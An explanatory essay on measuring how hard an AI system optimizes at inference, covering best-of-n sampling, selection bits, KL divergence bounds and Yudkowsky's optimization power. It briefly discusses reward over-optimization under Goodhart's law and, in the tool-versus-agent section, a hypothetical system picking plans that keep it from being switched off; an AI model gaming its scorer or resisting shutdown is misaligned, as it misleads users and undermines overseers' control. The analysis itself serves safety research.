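# Measuring how hard an AI system optimizes at inference: selection bits and divergence from a base policy

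## The base policy, the scorer and the units of measurement

Optimization at inference improves an AI system's output while the system runs, rather than beforehand through training. The simplest form needs only a language model and a way to grade what it writes. For example, when a user asks a factual question, the model writes 64 separate drafts of an answer, a second program scores each draft, and the user sees only the draft with the highest score. The model is unchanged, but the user gets a different and often better answer than a single draft would have given.

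This procedure is best-of-n sampling, here with n = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also calls it "rejection sampling" and "reranking". *WebGPT* (2021) applies it to a system that answered questions by browsing the web. One version of the system made 64 attempts at each question and kept the one that a scoring model ranked first.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much optimization this involves. One is the logarithm of the number of drafts. Another is how far selection has moved the system's behavior from where it started. Others are based on the size of the search, or on how unlikely such a good result would have been without it. These measures give different values, and a few definitions will help explain why.

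### What gets drawn and what does the ranking

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question and draws one at random according to those probabilities. That distribution, before the selection in question is applied, is the **base policy**, which many papers call the reference policy. A **candidate** is one draw from it, usually a complete output and sometimes a single step of one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines best-of-n as taking n independent samples from the reference policy for a given prompt, ranking them by a reward function and returning the top one. Independent means that no sample is influenced by the others. With n = 1 there is nothing to select between, so the result is the unchanged base policy, which gives any measure built on this set-up a natural zero.

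The base policy includes any training and tuning done before the point where measurement starts, so it need not be a raw model fresh from its first training. The 64 attempts in *WebGPT* came from a model that its developers had already trained to imitate human demonstrations. They had also tuned its sampling temperature, which controls how varied the draws are, partly by using the reward model's scores. A measurement that starts from this base policy leaves out the earlier optimization, so two developers who start measuring from different points will report different numbers for the same finished system.

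The **scorer** is the function that ranks the candidates. For code it might be a test suite. For prose it is often a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score it assigns is the **proxy reward**, and the quality that the score stands in for is the **true reward**. Developers use a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure. OpenAI, for example, would like to optimize how helpful a response is or how factually accurate a claim is, but a person has to check these carefully, which is impractical for 64 drafts of every answer.

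Researchers also choose what counts as the true reward partly for convenience. Human preferences can fail to reflect what people care about, a problem that OpenAI acknowledges but sets aside. Experimenters often replace human judgments with a model's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans, and its labels train a second, proxy reward model. Experimenters can then compute the "true" score of any output, but that score is still a model's judgment.

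The draft selected from 64 candidates is the one with the highest proxy reward. It may be the best answer, or it may have won because the reward model scores confident phrasing too highly and this draft was the most confident. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* traces the law to a 1984 remark by Goodhart about statistical regularities. Adding candidates raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance that the scorer's errors decide which draft wins. Past some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, a stage researchers call over-optimization.

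### Bits, nats and KL divergence

A **bit** is one halving of the possibilities. Choosing one draft from 64 takes six halvings (to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1), so it amounts to six bits. In general, the count is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, log2 n, and we call it **selection bits**. The formula also works when n is not a power of two, so choosing one draft from 100 amounts to about 6.64 bits.

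Each additional bit requires twice as many drafts, and so twice as much compute to write them. Going from 64 to 128 drafts, for example, adds only one bit. The first three bits take just 8 drafts, but reaching twelve would take 4,096.

Mathematicians tend to prefer logarithms to base e (about 2.718), which give the same quantity in **nats**. One nat is about 1.443 bits, so the six bits in the example are about 4.16 nats. Papers on reward models mostly use nats, often without a stated unit, so figures may need converting before they can be compared.

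Selection bits describe the menu. They depend on n and on nothing else, and in particular not on what the scorer does with its choice. **KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how much the distribution of outputs has changed. In words: take an output that the system produces after selection, work out how many times likelier selection has made it than it was under the base policy, and take the logarithm of that ratio. Then average over all the outputs that the system produces after selection, each weighted by how often it now comes up. Writing p for the base policy and q for the policy after selection,

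KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

where the sum runs over every possible output y.

A coin is enough to show it working. The base policy is a fair coin, and some process moves it to 99% heads. Heads has become 1.98 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of 1.98 is about 0.683. Tails has dropped to 0.02 times its former probability, with a logarithm of about −3.912. Heads now comes up 99% of the time and tails 1%, so the average is

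0.99 × 0.683 + 0.01 × (−3.912) ≈ 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits.

If the coin always landed heads, the divergence would be one bit. This fits the earlier definition, because ruling out tails removes one of two equal possibilities. OpenAI gives the general version. If a system keeps drawing from the base policy until a draw lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands there. A set that holds half of the base policy's probability therefore gives one bit, and one that holds a sixty-fourth gives six.

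Returning the best of 64 drafts gives less than six bits of KL divergence, because the best draft need not fall in the top sixty-fourth of the distribution. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence for the best of n drafts is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

KL divergence is sometimes described as a distance, but it differs from ordinary distance in one important respect: swapping the two distributions changes the answer. For the coin, averaging over the fair coin's outcomes instead gives

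0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats, or 2.33 bits,

more than twice the first figure. Push the coin to 100% heads and the gap becomes absolute. The first direction stops at one bit, while the second goes to infinity, because the fair coin keeps producing an outcome that the new coin never produces.

Neither direction is correct in general. For selection, the usual choice is to average over the outputs of the selected policy, as Beirami and colleagues do, and "KL divergence" means that direction from here on unless stated otherwise. Selection can only return outputs that the base policy could produce, so the ratio q/p never has a zero denominator. The other direction would be infinite for a filter that completely blocks even one very rare output, although such a filter would hardly ever change what is returned.

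### Work, change and improvement

A number attached to the 64 drafts could measure the work that went into them, the change in what the system outputs, or the improvement toward some goal. People use the word "optimization" for all three, and they are easy to confuse because they usually rise together. A few variations on the example show how they differ.

If a random number generator replaces the scorer, the system still writes 64 drafts and picks one, so it does about the same work and the selection bits still come to six. But the user receives what is in effect an ordinary draft, so the KL divergence and the expected improvement are both zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes this comparison in an exercise where the reader selects model outputs for further training, once with a reward model and once at random. If the reward model's selection does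 no better than the random one, either the reward model or the outputs it had to choose from gave no useful signal.

If the scorer instead gives the longest draft the highest score, the system uses about the same amount of computation and its output distribution shifts considerably, but there is no reason to expect the answers to be more accurate, and they may well be worse.

Outputs can also change a lot with little work at inference. Beirami and colleagues mention a line of research on distilling best-of-n, which means training a new model to produce directly what the old model produced only after selection. If the training succeeds perfectly, the new model writes one draft where the old system wrote 64. Almost all of the work at inference is gone because the developers did it in advance, during training. The change in outputs is as large as before when measured against the old base policy,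 but zero when measured against the new model's own distribution.

The literature uses more than one of these meanings. OpenAI treats KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done" and uses the expected true reward to measure how well that optimization worked. It accounts separately for the extra computation required. Beirami and colleagues use the same formula but aim to keep the divergence small, because little drift from the reference policy implies that the model has largely kept the abilities it had.

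Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the goal instead. Given a preference ordering over outcomes and some account of what would happen without optimization, it measures how improbable it would have been, without optimization, to get an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The measure does not depend on the number of attempts. One reader complained about this omission. Another thought that a process able to find the highest of many hills must be more powerful than one that climbs a single hill, even if the two end points are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he was not measuring. That seems right, and it means that a low score is not evidence that a system did little work, since a system can run for a week and achieve something that would probably have happened anyway.

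### Why anyone wants a number

Part of the motivation comes from an argument about tools and agents. Around 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against him, quotes the passage. As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. Karnofsky divided such software into two steps. The first computes which action would score highest. In the second, a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries it out. He thought it was a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" anything.

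The tool and the agent share the first step, which has candidates, a scorer and a single winner, much like the 64 drafts. Calling a system a tool therefore tells us what happens to the winning plan, but not how hard the system searched for it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a sufficiently capable tool will contain its own search processes and planners, and that these could come upon dangerous intermediate steps while working out an answer. It also points out that a neural network can vary how long it computes on a given input, and that text generators can explore many continuations at runtime before choosing one.

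A defender of tools can still reasonably reply that a plan on a screen does nothing until somebody acts on it, and that person can read it first. The essay answers that people stop checking as their trust grows, as drivers do when they follow a map's directions. How well the human check works seems to depend on what the first step produces. A plan chosen over ten thousand others by a scorer that nobody fully understands is harder to check than a route to the airport.

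Systems can search to different degrees. One might compare two phrasings of a sentence, while another compares thousands of plans with fifty steps each. A developer can go from 4 drafts to 64 to 4,096 by changing one setting, with no new training. To say that some amount of internal search is acceptable in a tool but a larger amount calls for more caution, we need a way to measure how much a system searches.

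The available quantities may not be the right ones. If two systems each choose the best of 64 candidates, both score six selection bits, even if one picks the most courteous wording for an email and the other picks the plan most likely to keep the system from being switched off. Most people would worry only about the second. KL divergence and optimization power take in more than the number of candidates, so they might distinguish such cases better, or they might only measure the same thing more precisely. We should ask whether each measure tracks the risk that comes from a system pursuing goals or only the effort that went into its output.

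## Best-of-n sampling: from the number of candidates to KL divergence

Choosing the best of 64 drafts applies six bits of selection, but the KL divergence from the base policy is less than six bits. A short calculation gives the difference. That calculation is nearly exact for long, varied outputs, but it can be badly wrong for short answers and for scorers that only give a pass or a fail.

### Deriving the formula

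A reward model's scale is arbitrary, so the first step is to replace each draft's score with its quantile, the fraction of base-policy drafts that score no higher. A draft at quantile 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base policy's drafts. The replacement does not change which draft wins, because the draft with the highest score also has the highest quantile. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, says that one advantage of best-of-n is that changing the scorer's scale makes no difference as long as the order of the drafts stays the same.

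We assume for now that no two outputs have the same score and that each output has negligible probability. The quantile of an ordinary draft is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer rewards. For example, one draft in ten lands in the top tenth on average.

If we draw n drafts, the best one falls below quantile t only if all n do, which happens with probability t^n. With 64 drafts and t = 0.99, that probability is about 0.53, so the best draft has about a 47% chance of being in the top 1%. Differentiating t^n shows that the best draft's quantile u has density n·u^(n−1).

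An ordinary draft's quantile has a density of 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the likelihood ratio, the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at quantile u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a general version of this for continuous distributions. With 64 drafts, selection makes an output at the top 64 times as likely. It leaves the probability unchanged at about the 93.6th percentile and lowers it for everything below that. At the median, the ratio is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

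The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that selection returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log[ n·u^(n−1) ] du

The logarithm splits into log n, which is constant, and (n − 1)·log u. Integration by parts shows that log u averages −1/n over the winning drafts, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, or 4.58 bits.

The result does not depend on what the scorer measures, as long as the outputs are varied enough. Ranking drafts alphabetically produces the same 3.17 nats as using the best reward model available. The random number generator from the earlier example is an exception only because it gives the same text a new score each time, so no text has a fixed quantile.

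### Why the divergence is less than log n

Best-of-n sampling makes an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. An output must be among the n drafts to be selected, and the chance that it appears in n draws is at most n times the chance that it appears in one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) relies on this limit, as do the bounds on harm discussed later. When individual outputs are rare, the likelihood ratios of the best ones come arbitrarily close to n, so log n is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

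KL divergence averages over all the winners, and the ratio is smaller for most of them because they fall slightly below the top. The best of 64 drafts lands in the top sixty-fourth of the distribution only about 63% of the time.

The shortfall, (n − 1)/n, rises toward one nat (1.44 bits) as n grows. It matters a lot when n is small. With four drafts, the divergence is less than half of log n. With 60,000 drafts, it is about 91% of log n, and the shortfall hardly matters. OpenAI accordingly describes the naive guess, that best-of-n is something like taking the top of the distribution, as roughly correct.

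Some later work uses log n as a simpler upper bound on the divergence. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) derive this bound and note that it is looser than the formula above. Their derivation uses soft selection, a variant from Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) that picks the winner at random, with odds favoring higher scores.

### The win rate and some values

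The win rate also describes the effect of selection. It measures how often the selected draft scores higher than a fresh draft from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Without selection, the win rate is 50%. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n it is at most n/(n + 1).

The fresh draft and the n candidates all came from the same distribution, so without ties each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draft is therefore the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the selected draft beats it with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the selected draft's probability of winning.

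| Drafts (n) | log n (nats) | Selection bits | KL bound (nats) | KL bound (bits) | Win-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80.0% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 6.00 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 15.87 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 99.998% |

The last row is there because OpenAI calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to reach 10 nats, a level its reinforcement learning had reached in practice.

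The win rate gets close to 100% with relatively few drafts. Going from 1,000 drafts to 60,000 adds about a tenth of a percentage point to it, while the KL bound rises by four nats. A developer who watched only the win rate would conclude that almost nothing had changed. The same scorer also picks the answers and judges whether they win, so answers can have a 98.5% win rate even if people like them less than before.

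### From equality to upper bound

For several years researchers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives this formula in a footnote as an analytic calculation of the KL divergence of a best-of-n policy. The paper also compares best-of-n, using up to 2,048 drafts, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but PPO had moved further from the starting model.

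OpenAI also called the formula exact, provided that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A real language model never meets this condition, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many outputs, and at least one of them must have positive probability.

Other papers then used the formula without mentioning the condition. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines the KL distance for best-of-n as this function of n and uses it to measure the degree of optimization. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports 3.17 nats for best-of-64. That figure comes from the formula and would be the same for any model and any scorer, but it appears in the same table as divergences measured by sampling 2,000 texts and computing their probabilities.

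Beirami and colleagues showed that the equality is false and that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with just two outputs, each with probability one half, and a scorer that prefers the second. It is the fair coin again, with heads as the better outcome. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips come up tails, which has probability 1/2^n. The exact divergence is

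KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h is the entropy of a coin with that probability of tails, −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x).

With two flips, the divergence is 0.13 nats and the formula gives 0.19. With four, the divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. From five flips on, the formula exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the largest possible divergence from a fair coin and is reached only when the outcome is certain. At n = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, and it grows without limit as n increases.

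Selection bits have the same problem when used to measure change. The probability of heads on a fair coin can at most double, so the largest likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, no matter how many flips there are. The value log n equals the log of the largest likelihood ratio only when the best outputs are individually rare, and is otherwise an upper bound.

The derivation goes wrong by counting movement between quantiles that correspond to the same output. Each output occupies an interval of the quantile scale as wide as its base-policy probability, and heads occupies the interval from 0.5 to 1. As n grows, the winning quantile moves from around 0.7 to around 0.99, and the integral counts this as further change even though the output is still heads.

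Beirami and colleagues prove their bound the same way. An output that occupies the stretch from a to b wins with probability b^n − a^n. For each output, they take the KL divergence of the winner's density within its stretch from a flat density there. Multiplied by the output's chance of winning, this is the amount the formula overcounts for that output. KL divergence cannot be negative, so the formula is never too low.

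Their proof assumes finitely many outputs, each with a different score. The second assumption fails for a pass/fail test suite, where thousands of programs share a score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, responded to an early version of their paper with another proof, which allows ties.

Mroueh begins with random numbers from an exponential distribution, for which the divergence between the largest of n numbers and a single number is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. One mapping turns these numbers into scores without changing their order, and a second turns scores into outputs, choosing at random where several outputs share a score. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same mapping to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between outputs is at most the divergence between the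 exponential numbers. The two divergences are equal if every output has a unique score, there are infinitely many outputs and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

### The same bound for other divergences

The data-processing inequality holds for many divergences between distributions, so Mroueh's argument gives a limit for each of them. The values for 64 drafts follow from his formulas.

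| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | Value at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over selected outputs | log n − (n − 1)/n | 3.17 nats |
| KL divergence, averaged over base-policy outputs | n − 1 − log n | 58.8 nats |
| Total variation | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.92 |
| Hellinger | 2(1 − √n)²/(n + 1) | 1.51 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 31.3 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | log[ n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ] / (α − 1) | 3.47 nats for α = 2 |

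Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest change in the probability of any event. Here that event is the output beating the 93.6th percentile, which happens with about 6% of ordinary drafts and about 98.5% of selected ones. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so, like the win rate, it has almost stopped increasing by this point.

The second row gives KL divergence in the opposite direction, often called "forward" KL in papers. It grows in proportion to n rather than to its logarithm. Doubling the drafts from 64 to 128 adds about 0.7 nats in the usual direction and about 63 in the forward direction. Forward KL grows faster because it averages over the base policy's drafts, including mediocre ones, and each added candidate makes a mediocre draft less likely to be selected. Best-of-n can therefore look like a small or a large change, depending on which policy's outputs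 one averages over. The usual direction is the one to use for judging how unusual the returned answers are, while forward KL is relevant to how much of the model's ordinary behavior has disappeared.

Rényi divergence connects selection bits and KL divergence. Its order α controls how much weight the largest likelihood ratios receive. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes the KL formula, and as α grows without limit, the bound approaches log n. For varied outputs, then, selection bits and KL divergence are the same measure at different values of α. Selection bits depend only on the output whose probability increased by the largest factor, while KL divergence averages over outputs.

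### How large the error can be

Whether the KL formula is accurate depends mostly on how often the model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n − 1) · Σ p(y)²,

where p(y) is the base-policy probability of output y. The sum is the probability that two independent drafts come out identical. Among n drafts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the limit on the error is four times the expected number of identical pairs.

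If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. With 64 drafts, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. With 1,000 drafts, the limit is about 1 in 20 million. An essay of several hundred words easily meets these limits because even its most likely wording is extremely improbable, but the name of a capital city does not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the formula may still be close when the condition isn't met.

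They also prove a lower bound on the formula's error, which shows that the error can be large. Let ε be the base-policy probability of the highest-scoring output. For large n, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at least about log(nε), which grows without limit as n increases. The formula therefore becomes inaccurate once nε is well above 1, when the highest-scoring output is expected to appear several times among the n samples.

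The divergence can never exceed log(1/ε), where ε is the base model's probability of giving the best answer, because selection cannot raise that probability above 1. Adding more drafts therefore eventually changes very little. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and the scorer ranks that answer highest, the divergence stays below 0.11 nats for any number of drafts.

The paper's experiments show the same pattern. When the model chooses uniformly among 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 outputs, the divergence levels off once the number of drafts is close to the number of outputs. The paper also tests Google's Gemma 9B IT on prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was quite inaccurate even with about 20 drafts. The paper describes these prompts as cherry-picked, so the results show that the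 error occurs on a real model but don't measure how common it is.

Another of their constructed cases shows that a flat curve may not stay flat. The model has five outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 drafts, the system nearly always finds the second-best output but almost never the best, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, where the formula gives 3.6. More drafts make little difference until around 10,000, when the best output starts to appear often and the divergence climbs toward 9.2 nats. A developer who stopped measuring at 100 drafts could conclude that the curve had leveled off and miss most of the increase.

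How much the error matters depends on what the number is used for. An upper bound is enough for Beirami and colleagues, who want to limit drift from the base policy. Published charts of reward against KL divergence that rely on the formula don't make best-of-n look better than it is. The comparison with PPO in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also still holds, since the true divergence of best-of-n can't be larger than the value used in the paper. But an upper bound is much less useful for measuring how hard a system optimizes, because a bound of 3.17 nats is consistent with both a large change in the outputs and almost none.

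### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the divergence exactly requires the score and probability of every possible output, which is hopeless for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the draft that wins and its probability ε under the base policy, which the model can report:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [ log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ] / ε )

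The factor (1 − ε)^n is the chance that an output with probability ε never appears in n drafts. For a very rare output, this factor is close to 1 and d(ε) is close to the old formula. If the output is common enough to appear in almost every set of n drafts, the factor is close to 0 and d(ε) is close to log(1/ε). The estimate moves from the first case toward the second as the model becomes more repetitive.

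Part of the justification is proved. If ε is the probability of the model's highest-scoring possible output, then d(ε) is an upper bound on the true divergence. That output is unknown, so the practical version uses the probability of each run's winner instead and averages the results over runs. Each result is provably between zero and the value from the old formula.

The researchers have no proof that the average is still an upper bound on the true divergence, but they report that the bound held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. Anyone who needs a guaranteed upper bound can average the simpler expression log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε) instead. The researchers prove that this average is never below the true divergence, though it overstates it by nearly a nat when outputs are rare.

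The estimate followed the true divergence closely in their examples, but it can vary a lot between runs. In the case with five outputs, a run of 100 drafts usually misses the best output and gives a low estimate, while the occasional run that finds it gives a much higher one. If there are only a few runs, they could easily all miss it. Each run also requires n drafts, so even the bounded number of runs they recommend can take a lot of compute when n is large.

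### Scorers that only pass or fail

Many of the most useful scorers give only two values, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. If several candidates pass, the system returns one of them without regard to its content, for example the first.

Let p be the base policy's pass rate. The system returns a passing output unless all n candidates fail, so its own pass rate is s = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Selection does not favor one passing output over another, or one failing output over another. All of the change is therefore in the balance between passing and failing, and the exact divergence is

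KL = s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log[ (1 − s)/(1 − p) ].

As n grows, s approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p). The two-outcome coin is the special case p = 1/2.

| Drafts (n) | General bound (nats) | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.71 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 6.91 |

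In the row for 64 drafts, the same six selection bits produce a divergence of 0.69 nats on an easy task, 2.29 on a moderately hard one and 0.20 on a very hard one. Selection changes little on the easy task because half of the drafts already pass. On the very hard task, usually none of the drafts pass, so the user gets an ordinary failing draft about 94% of the time. The number of drafts is the same in these two cases and the divergence is low in both, so the pass rate is needed to distinguish them well.

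This also shows that long, varied outputs are not enough to make the formula accurate. Even if a model never writes the same thousand-line program twice, a pass/fail scorer still sorts all its programs into two groups. The condition on n²δ applies only to scorers that give every output a different score, which a test suite does not do.

The limit log(1/p) is also the smallest KL divergence from the base model, in nats, that a system can have if it always passes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the base model restricted to its correct outputs attains this minimum, and that every other policy whose outputs are all correct is further from the base model. Best-of-n approaches the minimum as n grows. A system that always passes can also diverge much further. If it always returned the same correct program, one that the base model would write once in a million attempts,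 its divergence would be 13.8 nats, and it would have lost all the variety in the base model's correct answers.

A system that keeps writing drafts until one passes reaches the limit exactly, as in the earlier case of drawing until a draw lands in a chosen set. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. It takes 1/p drafts on average, where p is the chance that an ordinary draft passes. The same holds for a numerical score if passing means reaching a threshold.

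If outputs are varied and the scorer produces no ties, best-of-n with 64 drafts has a divergence of 3.17 nats and a win rate of 98.5%. For the same divergence, rewind-and-repeat needs a threshold that about 4.2% of drafts reach, so it writes about 24 drafts on average, and its win rate is 97.9%. Best-of-n therefore has a slightly higher win rate but needs well over twice as many drafts.

The number of drafts in rewind-and-repeat varies from run to run, so there is no fixed n to take the logarithm of, but the divergence is easy to estimate. If the first passing draft is number M, the estimate is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M − 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this sum averages exactly log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. A run that succeeds on the eighth draft gives 2.59 nats, and one that succeeds on the first gives zero. An estimate from a single run is noisy, but the method doesn't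 require knowing the pass rate or the probability of any output.

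## Optimization power: how unlikely the result would have been by default

Yudkowsky's optimization power counts a change in what a system produces only if the change moves the result up a chosen ranking of outcomes. This makes it narrower than KL divergence, which counts any change, even one that comes from ranking drafts alphabetically.

### From counting outcomes to a default distribution

The simplest version in *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the result. If a system reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because realistic fractions are tiny. For example, someone who randomly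 reordered the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

The term "optimization power" is not standard. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page of definitions from a group that works on the theory of agents, defines it as optimization per unit of time, as power in physics is energy per unit of time. Here the term has Yudkowsky's meaning.

A weakness of counting is that the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives an example. Suppose a list has one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold, and someone adds a huge number of outcomes in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the laws to hold now looks like a very powerful optimizer without having done anything.

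The remedy is to weight each outcome by its probability under a **default distribution**, which describes what would happen without optimization. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for this, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use it throughout:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(the default does at least as well as x).

Two bits now means that the default would have done at least this well a quarter of the time. Outcomes that break the laws of physics have almost no probability under the default, so adding them to the list of possible outcomes barely changes the score. When an action can lead to several outcomes, its optimization power is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is given the action.

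### The score of the best of n drafts

For a language model, the base policy can serve as the default. Suppose again that no two outputs tie and no single output is likely. If the winning draft is at quantile u, a fraction 1 − u of the base policy's drafts do at least as well, so its optimization power is −log(1 − u).

For a single ordinary draft, this score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one nat. That is the distribution Mroueh used to prove the KL bound, and it also describes the lifetime of a light bulb that never wears out but has a constant chance of failing. The best of n drafts has the largest of n such scores, so finding its average is like asking when the last of n bulbs fails. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n units of time on average. The remaining n − 1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on until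 the last bulb, which takes a whole unit. The expected optimization power is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n nats,

which is the harmonic number Hₙ. For 64 drafts it is 4.74 nats, or 6.84 bits.

| Drafts (n) | Expected optimization power (bits) | Selection bits | KL bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 6.84 | 6.00 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 9.97 | 8.52 |
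| 60,000 | 16.71 | 15.87 | 14.43 |

One reason for the gap is that a single draft, with no selection, already scores 1.44 bits on average (top row). The average is above zero because only the worst outcome scores zero. Subtracting this starting value leaves a gain of 5.40 bits for 64 drafts.

The rest of the gap comes from how each measure treats a lucky or an unlucky run. Suppose the best of 64 drafts lands exactly at the top thousandth of the base distribution. Its optimization power is 9.97 bits, but selection has made it only about 60 times as likely as before, which is a log-ratio of 5.91 bits. Selection can't make any draft more than 64 times as likely. If the best draft is only at the median, its optimization power is 1 bit and its log-ratio is −57 bits. Optimization power is never negative and has no upper limit, whereas the log-ratio, which KL divergence averages, can be very negative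 and cannot exceed log n. That upper limit is the number of selection bits, which is the same whichever draft is selected.

As n grows, the differences between the columns approach constant values. Optimization power exceeds selection bits by about 0.83 bits and the KL bound by about 2.28 bits, and each doubling of n adds about one bit to all three. Any of the three is enough to tell whether one setting selects harder than another.

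The choice of ranking matters much more. If the scorer favors drafts that come early in the alphabet, the winner has 6.84 bits when we rank outcomes alphabetically. When we rank them by quality, it has only 1.44 bits, the same as an unselected draft, assuming alphabetical order is unrelated to quality. If the scorer reliably picks the worst of the 64 drafts, the winner has about 0.02 bits when ranked by quality. KL divergence is the same in all these cases. Comparing optimization power under the proxy reward and the true reward therefore gives some evidence of whether the search selected for what its designers wanted.

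When outputs can tie, the harmonic number is only an upper bound, like the KL formula. On a pass/fail test with pass rate p, every passing output scores log(1/p) and every failing one scores zero. On the very hard task from before, where one draft in a thousand passes, at least one of 64 drafts passes about 6% of the time, so the selected draft scores 0.62 bits on average.

### Objections about the default

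Many objections to optimization power concern the default distribution. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution that reflects this must already include information about which tasks are hard, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

The reply used a robot that tidies a room. Its owner believes that without the robot the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048, so when the robot tidies it, the result counts as log₂ 2048, or 11 bits. This figure depends heavily on the owner's belief, which one can test by setting up the same mess twice, putting the robot in only once, and recording what happens each time. The test is easy to run with a language model, because one can sample as many unselected drafts as needed from the base policy.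 But verifying that a particular output represents 20 bits still takes millions of drafts, since only about one in a million would match it. Yudkowsky did not expect exact values for most real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods against.

The evaluator also has to choose how strong the default should be. Yudkowsky observed that people tend to judge a machine's solution against the solutions that would occur to them without effort, so they give almost no credit for an answer they find obvious, even if no snail would ever find it. Similarly, an essay scores much lower when the default is a well-trained base policy than when it is a random string of letters.

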